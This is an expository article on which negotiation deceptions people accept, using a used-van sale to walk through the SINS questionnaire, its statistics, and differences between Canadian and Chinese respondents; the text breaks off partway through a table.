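# Cultural and individual variation in what negotiators consider acceptable deception

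## The question: which deceptions would this person allow on their behalf?

Deception in negotiation means misleading the other party to get a better deal. It is common. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) cites one experiment in which more than a third of experienced negotiators deceived the other side, and another in which 53% lied. But people disagree about which deceptions are fair. *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (Lewicki and Robinson, 1998) notes that people see a tactic as unethical either because it breaks standards of truth-telling or because it breaks what they take to be the rules of negotiation. A tactic can break only one of these. For example, many negotiators think the rules permit a false "lowest price", even though it is untrue.

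The disagreement becomes a practical problem when one person bargains for another. Suppose the owner of a small firm sends a representative to sell a used van. The owner would take $9,000 if nothing better came along, so $9,000 is the reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. The gearbox slips when the engine is cold, and both the owner and the representative know it. The owner's only instruction is "get the best deal, whatever it takes". In the vocabulary of negotiation research the owner is the principal and the buyer is the counterpart. The representative may be an employee, a broker or an AI agent, and could do any of the following:

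- conceal the reservation price, by changing the subject when the buyer asks for it;
- claim a false lowest price ("the owner won't go below $10,500");
- invent a rival bid ("a dealer offered $10,800 this morning");
- mislead with true statements, by answering a question about the gearbox with "I drove it two hundred miles last week and it ran perfectly", when all those miles were on warm afternoons;
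- deny the fault ("the gearbox is fine");
- promise a repair that nobody will make ("we'll replace that rear door before you collect it").

Taken literally, "whatever it takes" permits every act on the list, but some owners who say it probably don't mean it literally. Which of these acts would this owner agree to, and could a representative work that out from what is known about people in general?

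This is a factual question about one person, separate from whether the deceptions are wrong. In *A lie is a lie*, Sherwood (2021) argues against the "special exemption thesis", the view that lying in business negotiations is not wrong, or is less wrong than lying elsewhere. A representative could accept Sherwood's argument and still not know what the owner would permit. The owner's permission also doesn't make a deception right or lawful.

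### Kinds of deception

Mason, Wiley and Ames, in *From belief to deceit*, define deception as a deliberate attempt to mislead another party, by presenting incorrect information or by concealing or misrepresenting information that party relies on when deciding to make the deal. Lying is narrower. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A representative who sincerely but wrongly thinks the gearbox is sound does not lie by saying so, and neither does one who misleads the buyer without making a statement. The statement must be addressed to a person but can pass through a machine (the entry's example is a false answer typed into a bank's cash machine), so a denial sent to the buyer's software agent can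 still be a lie to the buyer.

Not everyone accepts this definition. Some philosophers count any deceptive statement as a lie, even a true one, and others count withholding information as lying. An owner's answer to "may I lie for you?" therefore doesn't make clear which acts the owner would allow, and it is safer to describe the acts when asking.

The deceptions differ first in what the falsehood is about. A bluff gives a false impression of one's own limits, alternatives, eagerness or resolve, and the standard example is a false lowest price. A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact to the counterpart, for example about the goods or about another offer. Denying the gearbox fault and inventing a bid are both misrepresentations, though the invented bid is close to a bluff. A seller with no other buyers who says "I have options" is bluffing about alternatives, but one who claims that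 a dealer offered $10,800 this morning is making a false statement about a specific event. The distinction matters because the risks differ. The working-paper version of *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) separates lies about material facts, which can be fraud, from lies about one's walk-away point, which nobody can prove and negotiators almost expect.

A false promise is a commitment made with no intention of keeping it. A seller who means to replace the door but forgets has broken a promise without having made a false one. The distinction is harder to apply to representatives, who may sincerely promise a repair that the owner will never pay for. The Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale, the main questionnaire in this field, treats false promises as a separate category, as the mediator Pollack notes in a short account of it.

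Paltering is the active use of true statements to convey a false impression. It is distinguished by its form, so a negotiator can palter about a gearbox or about their alternatives to a deal. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. The recruiter truthfully tells her that the post drew more than 100 résumés and that the ten strongest applicants had interviews, which leads her to infer, wrongly, that she has rivals for the post.

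People who palter, or mislead with true statements, seem to care a good deal that every word is true. In an experiment in the 2014 version, 261 Americans imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and had to answer a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some could choose only between the truth and a flat lie, the others only between the truth and a palter. In both groups, deceiving the buyer doubled the chance of a sale from 30% to 60%. Of those who could lie, 56% did, compared with 73% of those who could palter. When the experimenters raised the lie's chance of success to 90% and left the palter's at 60%, 48% lied and 61% paltered. But Rogers and colleagues found that people who learn they were deceived judge a palter about as harshly as a false statement. An owner's opinion of paltering may well depend on whether the owner imagines doing it or being deceived by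 it.

Silence can also deceive. A seller who keeps the reservation price private withholds nothing the buyer had reason to expect. But if the buyer remarks "I take it the gearbox is sound" and the seller lets the remark pass, the buyer is relying on a belief the seller knows to be false. That is deception on Mason and colleagues' definition, and negotiation researchers call it a lie of omission. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) found that direct questions were particularly effective in curbing lies of omission but might increase the number of outright lies. In one of their simulations, the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, no seller volunteered the fault to a buyer who did not ask. An owner who is content for the representative to keep quiet about the gearbox therefore still has to decide what the representative may say if the buyer asks.

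Hard bargaining puts pressure on the counterpart without necessarily misleading them, as when a negotiator opens at $14,000 and then makes only very small concessions. The SINS scale groups the widely accepted hard tactics as "traditional competitive bargaining". But that category also includes feigned patience, and a seller who needs the cash by Friday but acts unhurried is bluffing about how eager they are to sell. Schweitzer et al. (2005), in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, call it an open question whether ethical and unethical competitive behaviour can be separated in practice. Feigned emotion is also hard to classify. Participants in *Lying and Smiling* judged it more appropriate to mislead a counterpart about one's feelings than about information relevant to the deal, such as one's needs or preferences.

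### Five attitudes that are easy to confuse

Take the invented rival bid. An owner might hold any one of these views without holding the others:

- inventing a bid is an acceptable thing to do in negotiation;
- I would invent one myself;
- other people invent them;
- I would approve if someone negotiating for me invented one;
- yes, invent one for this van and this buyer.

Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, measured acceptability by having MBA students in a negotiation course rate 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale from appropriate to inappropriate. Someone who rates a tactic as appropriate may still be unwilling to use it. For example, a person may think bluffing is fair but never do it because they lack the nerve.

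People's expectations of others are a poor guide to their own views. Mason and colleagues described three outlooks to 125 American adults: negotiation as a game in which deception and tricks are natural, as a weighing of costs and benefits, and as a matter of principle. Only 7% ranked the game first as a description of their own approach, but participants guessed on average that 28% of others would. The same pattern appeared among Chinese students and Turkish executives. So an owner who remarks that "everybody in this trade lies" has said little about what the representative may do.

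Few researchers have measured whether people approve of a representative's conduct, which is closer to what the van owner's representative needs to know. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. It adapted the SINS scale into an inventory of 17 tactics, rated from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In the first study, 741 Americans imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house, some in person and the rest through an artificial agent they would program. Those with an agent endorsed deceptive tactics somewhat more, averaging 4.17 against 3.86. These ratings still fall short of consent, which is a principal's agreement that a given tactic be used on their behalf in a given negotiation, because the participants had no particular counterpart in mind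 and no firm whose reputation was at stake.

Most of the research a representative could consult covers only the first two attitudes on the list, what people think is proper and what they say they would do themselves. According to the abstract of *Truth or consequences*, a study of the tactics negotiators actually use, the vast majority of earlier studies used questionnaires to measure ethical attitudes or intentions, or were otherwise limited in their empirical scope.

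### A few statistical notions

The surveys cover groups, but the representative acts for one owner. How well the survey results predict what that owner would allow depends on a few quantities, which Mell and colleagues' figures can illustrate.

Participants who imagined programming an agent gave an average rating of 4.17, with a standard deviation of 1.29. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 2.9 and 5.5, or from fairly reluctant to fairly willing. The two groups' averages differed by 0.31, about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a sample this large, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who imagined programming an agent would give the higher rating about 57 times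 in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

Mell and colleagues found a correlation (*r*) of 0.16 between people's experience of negotiating and their endorsement of deception. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in endorsement that goes along with differences in experience, which here is just under 3%. Knowing someone's experience therefore helps very little in predicting their rating. A guess that uses it will typically miss by about 1.23 points, compared with about 1.25 for a guess that ignores it.

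A base rate is the share of a group that holds a view. If the representative knows only that the van's owner is an American adult, the best available estimate of the chance that the owner sees negotiation chiefly as a game is the 7% that Mason and colleagues observed, not the 28% that their participants guessed. The 7% represents nine people out of 125, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 13%, and the participants were paid online workers, not a random sample of the country. The figure also measures how people see negotiation, not which deceptions they would allow. More than half the sample put weighing costs and benefits first, and such people might allow an invented bid in one deal and forbid it in the next.

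### The order of the inference

In the van example, the representative first has to name the tactic, because "deception" is too broad a category for a useful estimate. In Mell and colleagues' first study, the mean rating was 5.09 for withholding information and 3.69 for misrepresentation, a gap more than four times as large as the one between negotiating in person and through an agent. The representative then takes the base rate for that tactic in a group the owner belongs to, such as people from the same country, and adjusts it for whatever else is known about the owner and the deal. This might include the owner's age and trade, or that the buyer has been a customer for twenty years.

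All this gives, at best, a probability that the owner finds the tactic acceptable. The owner may still not consent to it, since someone who thinks invented bids are normal can refuse to have one made in the firm's name. The estimate then has to be tested against what owners say when asked. If owners allow only half of the tactics that the representative thought had an 80% chance of being allowed, the method is overconfident, and the representative would do better to call the owner.

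## Measuring what people find acceptable: the SINS scale and similar questionnaires

A representative who wants a base rate for invented bids or false promises has to start from questionnaires. Researchers give people a list of tactics and ask them to rate each one, usually from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (very appropriate). Many of these lists go back to Roy Lewicki, a management professor at Ohio State University, who proposed five types of questionable tactic in 1983. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister (2010), in *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences*, summarise them as follows:

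- traditional competitive bargaining, such as an exaggerated first offer;
- misrepresenting information, for example about the facts or about progress;
- bluffing, such as making promises one will not deliver;
- questionable ways of collecting information, such as feigning friendship to get it;
- influencing the counterpart's professional network, for example by discrediting them with their superiors.

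"Bluffing" is a confusing label here because the example is a false promise. A representative who reads in an older survey that managers disapprove of "bluffing" would need to check how the items were worded before concluding that a false claim about their lowest price would offend those managers.

Lewicki and Robinson surveyed two samples of business students to test whether people's ratings fall into groups like these. They found five groups of tactics, which were very similar in both samples and matched the theoretical types moderately well. According to Ohio State University's *MBA students have clear ideas of what is ethical in negotiations*, the students generally considered it acceptable to bluff about the deal they would take, inflate an opening demand and stall, but considered outright lies and bribery unethical. On that evidence, a typical business student selling the van would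 find the false lowest price acceptable but the denial about the gearbox unethical.

### How 30 tactics became five categories

Robinson and colleagues built the SINS scale from students' ratings of 30 tactics. According to Pollack's *How SINS ful Are You?*, the raters were 762 first-year MBA students in a required course on negotiation analysis. They were 26.5 years old on average and had about four years of work experience. Robinson and colleagues then used factor analysis to group the tactics.

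Factor analysis starts from correlations. Thirty tactics make 435 pairs, and for each pair one can calculate whether the students who rated one tactic leniently also rated the other leniently. The method then looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would produce roughly the same pattern of correlations. In the simplest case, where each tactic depends on only one factor, the model for a person's rating of a tactic is

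rating = loading × factor + remainder

with everything in standard units. The factor is the person's general leniency towards that kind of tactic, the loading is how closely the rating follows that leniency, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to the one tactic. If two tactics load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, their ratings should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they load on two unrelated factors, their ratings should hardly correlate at all.

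The 30 tactics yielded five factors, and Robinson and colleagues kept 16 items to measure them. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases examples from Pollack's account, and the right column applies them to the van.

| Category | Example | In the sale of the van |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | Disguising how good one's alternatives are | Acting as if other buyers were waiting |
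| Attacking an opponent's network | Trying to bring the other side's management round to one's own position | Ringing the buyer's boss to complain that the buyer is being unreasonable |
| False promises | Agreeing to do something in the knowledge that it will never get done | Promising to replace the rear door |
| Misrepresentation | Using data out of context to gain leverage | Quoting the fuel consumption from one long downhill run |
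| Inappropriate information gathering | Using a relationship to learn what the other side would pay | Asking a friend at the buyer's bank about the size of the loan |

The researchers chose the factor names after seeing which tactics went together. Robinson and colleagues originally called the information-gathering factor "misuse of information". The names can also make the tactics in a factor seem more alike than they are. Pollack's example of misrepresentation is data taken out of context, which may be true in every detail and would then be paltering. Denying the gearbox fault is an outright lie, but it belongs under the same heading.

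The categories group tactics whose ratings rise and fall together across people, so tactics in the same category can differ in how acceptable they are. Suppose every student rated one tactic exactly three points higher than another. The two sets of ratings would correlate perfectly and the tactics would fall into the same category, even if most students accepted the first and rejected the second. A representative therefore cannot assume that a category's average applies to every tactic in it.

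Volkema and colleagues report averages for four individual tactics, from 33 graduate students who took negotiation courses. They used Lewicki and colleagues' Incidents in Negotiation Questionnaire, a related 18-item list, and describe their averages as comparable to those in earlier work.

| Tactic | Mean rating (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending not to be in a hurry | 5.94 | 1.39 |
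| Exaggerating an offer or demand | 5.52 | 1.44 |
| Misrepresenting information | 3.85 | 2.15 |
| Making promises one cannot keep | 2.15 | 1.37 |

The standard deviations matter as much to a representative as the means. Most of these students accepted feigned patience and most rejected false promises, so the group average is a fair first guess about any one student's view of those two tactics. The average for misrepresentation, 3.85, is nearly useless as a guess because the standard deviation was 2.15, slightly more than the 2.0 or so expected if each student had picked a number from 1 to 7 at random. Some students must have found misrepresentation quite acceptable and others close to unacceptable.

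### Feigned emotion and SINS II

Factor analysis can only sort the tactics that researchers put on the list. The five original categories leave out feigned emotion, which many negotiators use and which people judge differently from false information, as *Lying and Smiling* showed. The later version of the scale, SINS II, adds it. Cohen's *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining* (2009), which used SINS II, lists feigning emotions to manipulate an opponent alongside attacks on networks, misrepresentation, false promises and inappropriate information gathering.

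Zhang, Liu and Liu, in *Approval of Using Negative Emotional Deception*, give a set of seven such items in Chinese, which they took from the research behind *Lying and Smiling*. A negotiator might, for instance:

- act bored with the other side, to suggest a loss of interest in the deal;
- look dejected, so that the other side thinks they are in a bad mood;
- show anger they don't feel, for strategic reasons;
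- pretend to be disgusted by something the other side has said;
- look frightened, so that the other side thinks they are nervous.

A van owner who would never lie about the gearbox might see nothing wrong with faking a wince and a long sigh when the buyer offers $8,000. The original 16 items don't measure opinions about this kind of emotional display.

Banai, Stefanidis and colleagues, who have surveyed employees in several countries, use a coarser measure with three headings: pretending, deceiving and lying. Three scores are easier to compare than five or six, but none of these headings corresponds to false promises or to bluffs about one's lowest price. The representative would have to check the individual items for those.

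### Scoring one person

Suppose the van's owner fills in a shortened questionnaire with two tactics from each category, rating each tactic from 1 to 7, where 7 means "very appropriate". It helps to check the scale's direction first, because the same ratings would mean the opposite if 7 meant "very inappropriate".

The owner gives 6 to an extreme opening demand and 7 to feigned patience, so traditional competitive bargaining averages 6.5. The two false promises get 1 each, so they average 1.0. The owner gives 5 to an invented rival offer but only 2 to a false statement about the condition of the goods, so misrepresentation averages 3.5. Attacks on the counterpart's network get 1 and 2, and the two ways of gathering information get 5 and 4. A second owner has milder opinions and rates every tactic 3 or 4.

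| Category | Van's owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Attacking an opponent's network | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| False promises | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Average of the five | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A representative who saw only the overall average could not tell these two people apart. The van's owner accepts feigned patience but completely rejects false promises, while the second owner has no firm view of either. A representative who took 3.4 to mean "moderately tolerant of deception" might falsely promise the new door, and the van's owner would be furious.

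The category averages help a good deal but don't solve the problem. Both owners score 3.5 on misrepresentation, yet the van's owner distinguishes sharply between inventing a bid and lying about the goods. The ten original ratings are a better guide to what this owner would allow than any summary of them.

Researchers have nevertheless often combined very different tactics. *Dancing on the Slippery Slope* (2016) criticises studies of information in negotiation for often treating competitive, questionable and unethical tactics as interchangeable. Volkema and colleagues themselves added up all 18 ratings to get one attitude score per student. A total is convenient for a study with 33 participants, which has too little data to analyse each category separately. But it leaves out most of what the representative wants to know when judging one person.

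### Are the scores consistent, and do they cover the right things?

A questionnaire is reliable to the extent that its scores are free of random noise. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who give a high rating to one item also tend to give high ratings to the others:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here *k* is the number of items, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Volkema and colleagues found an alpha of 0.89 for the total of their 18 items, and Zhang and colleagues found 0.72 for their seven items on feigned emotion. Most of this difference comes from the length of the lists. If the items on each list have similar variances, an alpha of 0.89 with 18 items implies an average correlation of about 0.31 between items, and 0.72 with seven items implies about 0.27.

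The same arithmetic shows why a high alpha is no evidence that a scale measures a single attitude. With a correlation as modest as 0.31, plenty of people could be lenient about one tactic and strict about another, and the total would still have an alpha near 0.9 because there are so many items. The four tactics in the table of averages above (feigned patience, exaggerated offers, misrepresentation and false promises) are rather loosely related. Their variances add up to about 10.5, while the variance of their sum is about 17.6, which gives an alpha of only 0.54.

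Even with an alpha of 0.89, an individual's score is noticeably imprecise. Totals in Volkema and colleagues' sample averaged 66.8, with a standard deviation of 16.9, so the typical error is about 16.9 × √(1 − 0.89) = 5.6 points. A student who scored 67 could have a true score anywhere from about 56 to 78, a range that includes roughly the middle half of the class.

Kröcher, Kesting and Smolinski (2025) examined SINS II on a larger scale, collecting 25 ratings from each of 495 respondents, or 12,375 in total. They found its reliability adequate but had three more serious doubts about its validity, meaning whether the scores reflect what they are supposed to.

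One is content validity, which is whether the items cover the subject properly. In the van example, a rating for misrepresenting information may not show what the owner thinks of a lie of omission about the gearbox, because the representative has stated nothing. The items about discrediting a counterpart with their superiors are of little use when the buyer is a plumber who works alone.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can also distort the ratings. Someone may rate false promises at 1 because that is what decent people are supposed to say. Students on a negotiation course might instead exaggerate what they accept to appear tough. The questionnaire that Volkema and colleagues used includes a statement that there are no right answers, which probably helps a little. The two biases carry different risks when a representative relies on an owner's answers.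 If the owner privately tolerates more than they admit, the representative may lose some money on the sale, whereas if the owner exaggerated their toughness, the representative may lie to a customer in their name.

Kröcher and colleagues also doubted the ratings of tactics that respondents don't know. Most people selling a used van, for example, have probably never considered hiring someone from the other side to get confidential information. Such a person may circle 4 because they have no idea, and that answer can't be distinguished from the 4 of someone who has thought about the tactic and is torn. Kröcher and colleagues (2026) have since combined SINS II with questions about what drives people to use the tactics.

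Some evidence also suggests that the scale measures something distinct. *Toward a better understanding of the mindsets of negotiators* (2020) introduced a questionnaire on how collaborative, curious and creative people are when they negotiate, and used a sample of 417 to show how it differs from a SINS scale. When guessing what a principal would accept, it would therefore be a mistake to assume that an owner who likes to look for solutions that suit both sides must object to bluffing. Cohen's results suggest that the scale's categories are also distinct from each other. In her two studies, empathy was associated with disapproval of misrepresentation and feigned emotion, while a tendency to feel guilt was associated with disapproval of false promises. If all the items measured one general attitude to deception, the same traits should predict every category.

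### "How appropriate is it?" and "How likely are you to do it?"

People rate each tactic on the Incidents in Negotiation Questionnaire twice, once for how appropriate it is and once for how likely they would be to use it. Volkema and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of ratings. They analysed only the appropriateness ratings because of this correlation and the high correlations found in earlier studies.

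That is a reasonable decision for a study of group trends, but a correlation of 0.70 leaves a lot of room for error in predictions about one person. Squared, it is 0.49, so about half of the variation in what people expect to do is associated with what they think is appropriate. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about one person in four will be in the more lenient half of the group on one question and the stricter half on the other. These people either think a tactic is fair but wouldn't use it, or would use it while thinking it wrong.

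A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the two ratings are. If everyone rated their own likelihood of making a false promise two points below its appropriateness, the correlation would be perfect, but a representative who used one rating in place of the other would be off by two points for everyone.

It isn't obvious which wording is better for the representative's purpose. An owner's estimate of their own behaviour depends partly on things unrelated to permission, such as whether they could keep a straight face. These don't matter when somebody else does the talking, which favours the appropriateness wording. But "how likely are you" at least makes the owner imagine a choice with consequences for themselves, while "how appropriate" can be answered with an opinion about negotiators in general. The "would you authorize this" wording that Mell and colleagues used suits the purpose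 better than either.

Another weakness of all these wordings is that respondents know very little about the situation. The instructions typically establish only that the negotiation is important to them. Respondents don't know whether the counterpart is a dealer or a nervous first-time buyer, or whether they will ever meet again. Presumably each person imagines these details differently, which may explain part of the disagreement in the ratings.

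### Do the ratings predict what people do?

Volkema and colleagues tested this directly by having 66 graduate students from two negotiation courses bargain by e-mail over a commercial property lease. Half acted for a telecommunications company that wanted premises, and half for the firm that managed the properties. The two groups came from different classes, so most students didn't know their counterparts. Each pair had two weeks to settle seven issues, including the rent, the length of the lease and parking. Several weeks earlier, the students on the telecommunications side had rated the 18 tactics.

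Three people then read the e-mails and counted four tactics: exaggerated offers, misrepresented information, feigned patience, and promises that the negotiator could not or would not keep. At least one side used such a tactic in 31 of the 33 negotiations, and both sides did in 22. The students on the telecommunications side used 3.1 on average.

Students who had rated the tactics as more appropriate used more of them. The correlation was 0.49, so the ratings account for about 24% of the variation in how many tactics students used. Predictions of that number are typically off by 2.7 without the ratings and by about 2.4 with them. With only 33 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.71. Volkema and colleagues call the result "initial support" for the idea that the questionnaire can predict behaviour, which seems about right.

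Surprisingly, the ratings of the four tactics they counted did worse than a total that includes irrelevant tactics, such as paying third parties for information. Their correlation was 0.33 and only marginally significant. The likely reason is that the four-item total is noisy, with an alpha of about 0.54, and noise limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything. Corrected for the unreliability of the ratings, the correlations are about 0.45 for the four tactics and 0.52 for the broader total, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. So the study gives no reason to think that a person's attitude to deception in general is a better guide than their attitude to the tactic in question. It suggests that a representative who asks the owner about a tactic should ask more than one question about it.

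The ratings were also a poor guide to which tactics the students would use. They had rated feigned patience and exaggerated offers as clearly acceptable and misrepresentation as doubtful, yet misrepresentation was the most common tactic in the e-mails. This may be partly because the readers counted any statement that went beyond the background information, such as a claim that the company had grown by 50% a year, as misrepresentation. Students in a role-play have to make up some details to keep the conversation going, and some of them may not have thought of this as lying. The students afterwards rated their own honesty at 6.1 out of 7 on average.

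People also judged these tactics differently when their counterparts used them. Before the negotiation, the students had rated exaggerated offers as acceptable (5.52). But the more often their counterparts exaggerated an offer or pretended not to be in a hurry, the less honest the students thought they were (a correlation of −0.42). An owner who calls a tactic appropriate on a questionnaire may therefore be thinking only of using it, not of how the buyer would feel about the firm afterwards.

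How the counterpart behaved mattered too. The best-fitting formula that Volkema and colleagues found was

tactics used = 0.060 × A + 0.004 × A × C − 1.984

where *A* is the student's total on the 18 ratings and *C* is the number of tactics the counterpart used. One can put in a strict student with a total of 50 and a lenient one with 84, which are about one standard deviation either side of the average.

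| | Counterpart uses no tactics | Counterpart uses five |
|---|---|---|
| Strict student (total 50) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lenient student (total 84) | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The formula accounts for about 41% of the variation, compared with 24% for attitude alone. The 41% probably overstates the theory's accuracy somewhat, because Volkema and colleagues fitted the formula to the same 33 negotiations it describes. The formula also can't show who provoked whom. *Truth or consequences*, a later study of actual conduct, found a similar pattern of retaliation, but with a limit. Negotiators who faced a few tactics responded with as many or more, while those who faced a large number responded with proportionately fewer. So a questionnaire that someone fills in calmly beforehand leaves out one of the main influences on their conduct, whether the other side has started lying.

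The evidence is mixed on whether people who are more accepting of deception get better deals. Robinson and colleagues found no direct relation between endorsing the less ethical tactics and performance in negotiation. *Lying and Smiling* found that approval of deception predicted both performance in a simulation and a person's reputation as a negotiator, but the relation depended on whether the deception concerned information or emotions. A representative can't infer that an owner who wants a good price also wants deception, because it isn't clear that tolerating deception brings a better price.

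The students in the leasing exercise bargained on behalf of a company, and the number of questionable tactics they used correlated with their own opinions of those tactics. The company was fictional, so it had no owner whose wishes they could consult. But if human representatives behave the same way in real negotiations, they follow their own idea of fair play by default, regardless of what the principal would have chosen.

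## How acceptance of bluffing, lying and false promises differs between countries

A representative who falls back on their own idea of fair play takes a bigger risk when the principal comes from another country. If the van's owner learnt to do business in Harbin and the representative learnt in Toronto, the representative would want to know which tactics people in the two places judge differently, and by how much.

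*Personality Effects on the Endorsement of Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies* (Liu, Ma and Liang, 2019) reports a survey of 258 business professionals in English-speaking Canada and 170 in mainland China, all attending weekend programmes at universities. Participants imagined negotiating for something very important and rated how appropriate each tactic on the 16-item SINS scale was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The Canadians answered in English and the Chinese in Mandarin.

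The last column of the table below shows the difference between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of answers within a country.

| Category | Canada: mean (SD) | China: mean (SD) | Difference | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 2.78 (0.88) | 2.87 (0.85) | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 2.41 (1.07) | 2.95 (0.99) | 0.54 | 0.5 |
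| Misrepresentation | 2.11 (0.85) | 2.42 (0.74) | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| False promises | 1.96 (0.91) | 2.40 (0.90) | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Attacking an opponent's network | 1.82 (0.84) | 2.49 (0.80) | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The Chinese participants were more accepting than the Canadians, but both groups leaned towards "inappropriate" in all five categories, with every average below 3, the midpoint of the scale.

These were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach, and the two groups differed. The Chinese participants were about five years older on average and included more women (54% against 44%). This mismatch probably doesn't explain the differences between countries, because older people and women have often been stricter about such tactics in earlier research, which should have made the Chinese group look less accepting. When Liu and colleagues allowed for age, gender, education, experience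 and personality, the countries still differed on all four categories other than traditional competitive bargaining.

### Hard bargaining and bluffs

The two countries differ least on the hard tactics that most negotiators expect, and that difference, 0.09, could easily be due to chance. Xiao and Ma (2015), in *Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan*, surveyed more than 600 business students about the same five categories. Students from mainland China and Taiwan considered questionable strategies more appropriate than the Canadians did, but Xiao and Ma thought their results also supported the existence of a set of strategies that people accept in all three places.

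This agreement may not extend to bluffing in general. Of the three items that measure traditional competitive bargaining, two are extreme opening demands, and only feigned patience is a bluff. None of the 16 items covers a false lowest price, which is probably the first bluff the van owner's representative would try. People who tolerate feigned patience may well tolerate "the owner won't go below $10,500" too, since both mislead the buyer only about the seller's own position, but this is a guess that the SINS comparisons don't test.

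In *East–West Differences in "Tricky" Tactics* (Rivers and Volkema, 2013), 161 Chinese and 146 Australian participants rated the appropriateness of 24 tactics in eight categories, including feigned emotion. Each participant imagined being the lead negotiator for a company selling an expensive turbine system. The company had missed its targets and would make a loss without the sale.

The Chinese participants were more accepting overall. In some cases they found feigning positive feelings more appropriate than the Australians did, but the results partly supported the opposite pattern for negative feelings, with the Australians more accepting. For example, a Chinese owner might be happy for the representative to pretend to like the buyer but dislike feigned anger at an offer of $8,000, while an Australian owner might feel the reverse.

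### False statements and false promises

Opinions differ more on false statements and false promises. In Liu and colleagues' samples, the Chinese average was higher by 0.31 for misrepresentation and by 0.44 for false promises. Rivers and Volkema likewise found that Chinese participants rated both as more appropriate than Australians did. The differences in their study were statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could still be small.

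The averages for misrepresentation are harder to apply to the van than they look, because half of the score reflects what people think of negotiators who deceive their own side. The SINS scale measures misrepresentation with four items. Two concern the counterpart: intentionally misrepresenting information to strengthen one's position, and denying the validity of true information that weakens it. The other two are about misleading one's own company over the nature or the progress of the negotiations. Chinese participants averaged 2.42 on misrepresentation, but a representative can't tell from that average how much is about lying to buyers and how much is about lying to people like the van's owner.

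The three items on false promises also describe different kinds of promise. One is guaranteeing that one's company will uphold the settlement while knowing that the company will probably break it. Another is promising future concessions in return for concessions now, with no intention of following through. The promise to replace the van's rear door resembles the second. An owner might judge a guarantee given in the firm's name more severely because the firm itself would be breaking it.

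The national differences could also come from differences in how people use a rating scale. If the Chinese participants were more inclined to circle numbers near the middle, their averages would move towards 3, and the categories furthest below 3 would move most. The table shows roughly this pattern. Moving each Canadian average about 40% of the way to the midpoint gives 2.87 for competitive bargaining, 2.48 for misrepresentation and 2.40 for false promises, which are almost exactly the Chinese averages.

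However, a preference for the middle of the scale should also have reduced the spread of answers. Shrinking every Canadian rating in this way would reduce the standard deviation for false promises from 0.91 to about 0.53, but the Chinese figure was 0.90. A simple preference for the middle therefore doesn't explain the data. It may still contribute to the difference, so a representative should hesitate to treat 0.31 or 0.44 of a point as a purely moral difference.

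Whatever the cause of the difference, the Chinese participants still disapproved of false promises on average (2.40). If the representative knows only that the owner does business in Harbin, the better guess is still that the owner would object to a false promise about the door.

### Gathering information and attacking the counterpart's network

The countries differ most on how a negotiator may treat the people around the counterpart. The largest gap, 0.67, is for attacking an opponent's network, which includes trying to get the counterpart fired and threatening to make them look foolish in front of their boss. The gap for information gathering is 0.54.

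Liu and colleagues link the ratings of information gathering to *guanxi*, the Chinese practice of building business on personal ties, which people maintain with gifts and favours. One of the three items describes learning about the counterpart's position by cultivating their friendship through expensive gifts, entertainment or "personal favors". The same act may look like bribery to someone in Toronto and ordinary courtesy to someone in Harbin. If so, the two groups may disagree about whether the item describes bribery, rather than about whether bribery is wrong.

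This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. It also fits the gifts better than the other two items, which are paying friends and contacts for information and hiring away one of the counterpart's teammates on condition that they bring confidential information. The study would support the explanation more strongly if the Chinese participants had accepted gifts much more readily than the Canadians but had similar views on poaching a teammate, but category averages can't show whether this was the case.

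Information gathering and attacks on networks have little bearing on the six possible deceptions in the sale of the van, but they do affect the total score. Averaged over the five categories, the Chinese participants scored 2.63 and the Canadians 2.22. More than half of that 0.41 difference comes from these two categories, so the total makes the countries look further apart on deceiving a counterpart than they are.

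### Do countries rank the categories in the same order?

If people in every country ranked the tactics in the same order of acceptability, a representative could manage without knowing the exact level of acceptance in the owner's country. The representative could expect an owner who allowed misrepresentation to allow feigned patience too, whatever the owner's nationality.

The Canadian and Chinese averages only partly support this.

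| Rank | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traditional competitive bargaining (2.78) | Inappropriate information gathering (2.95) |
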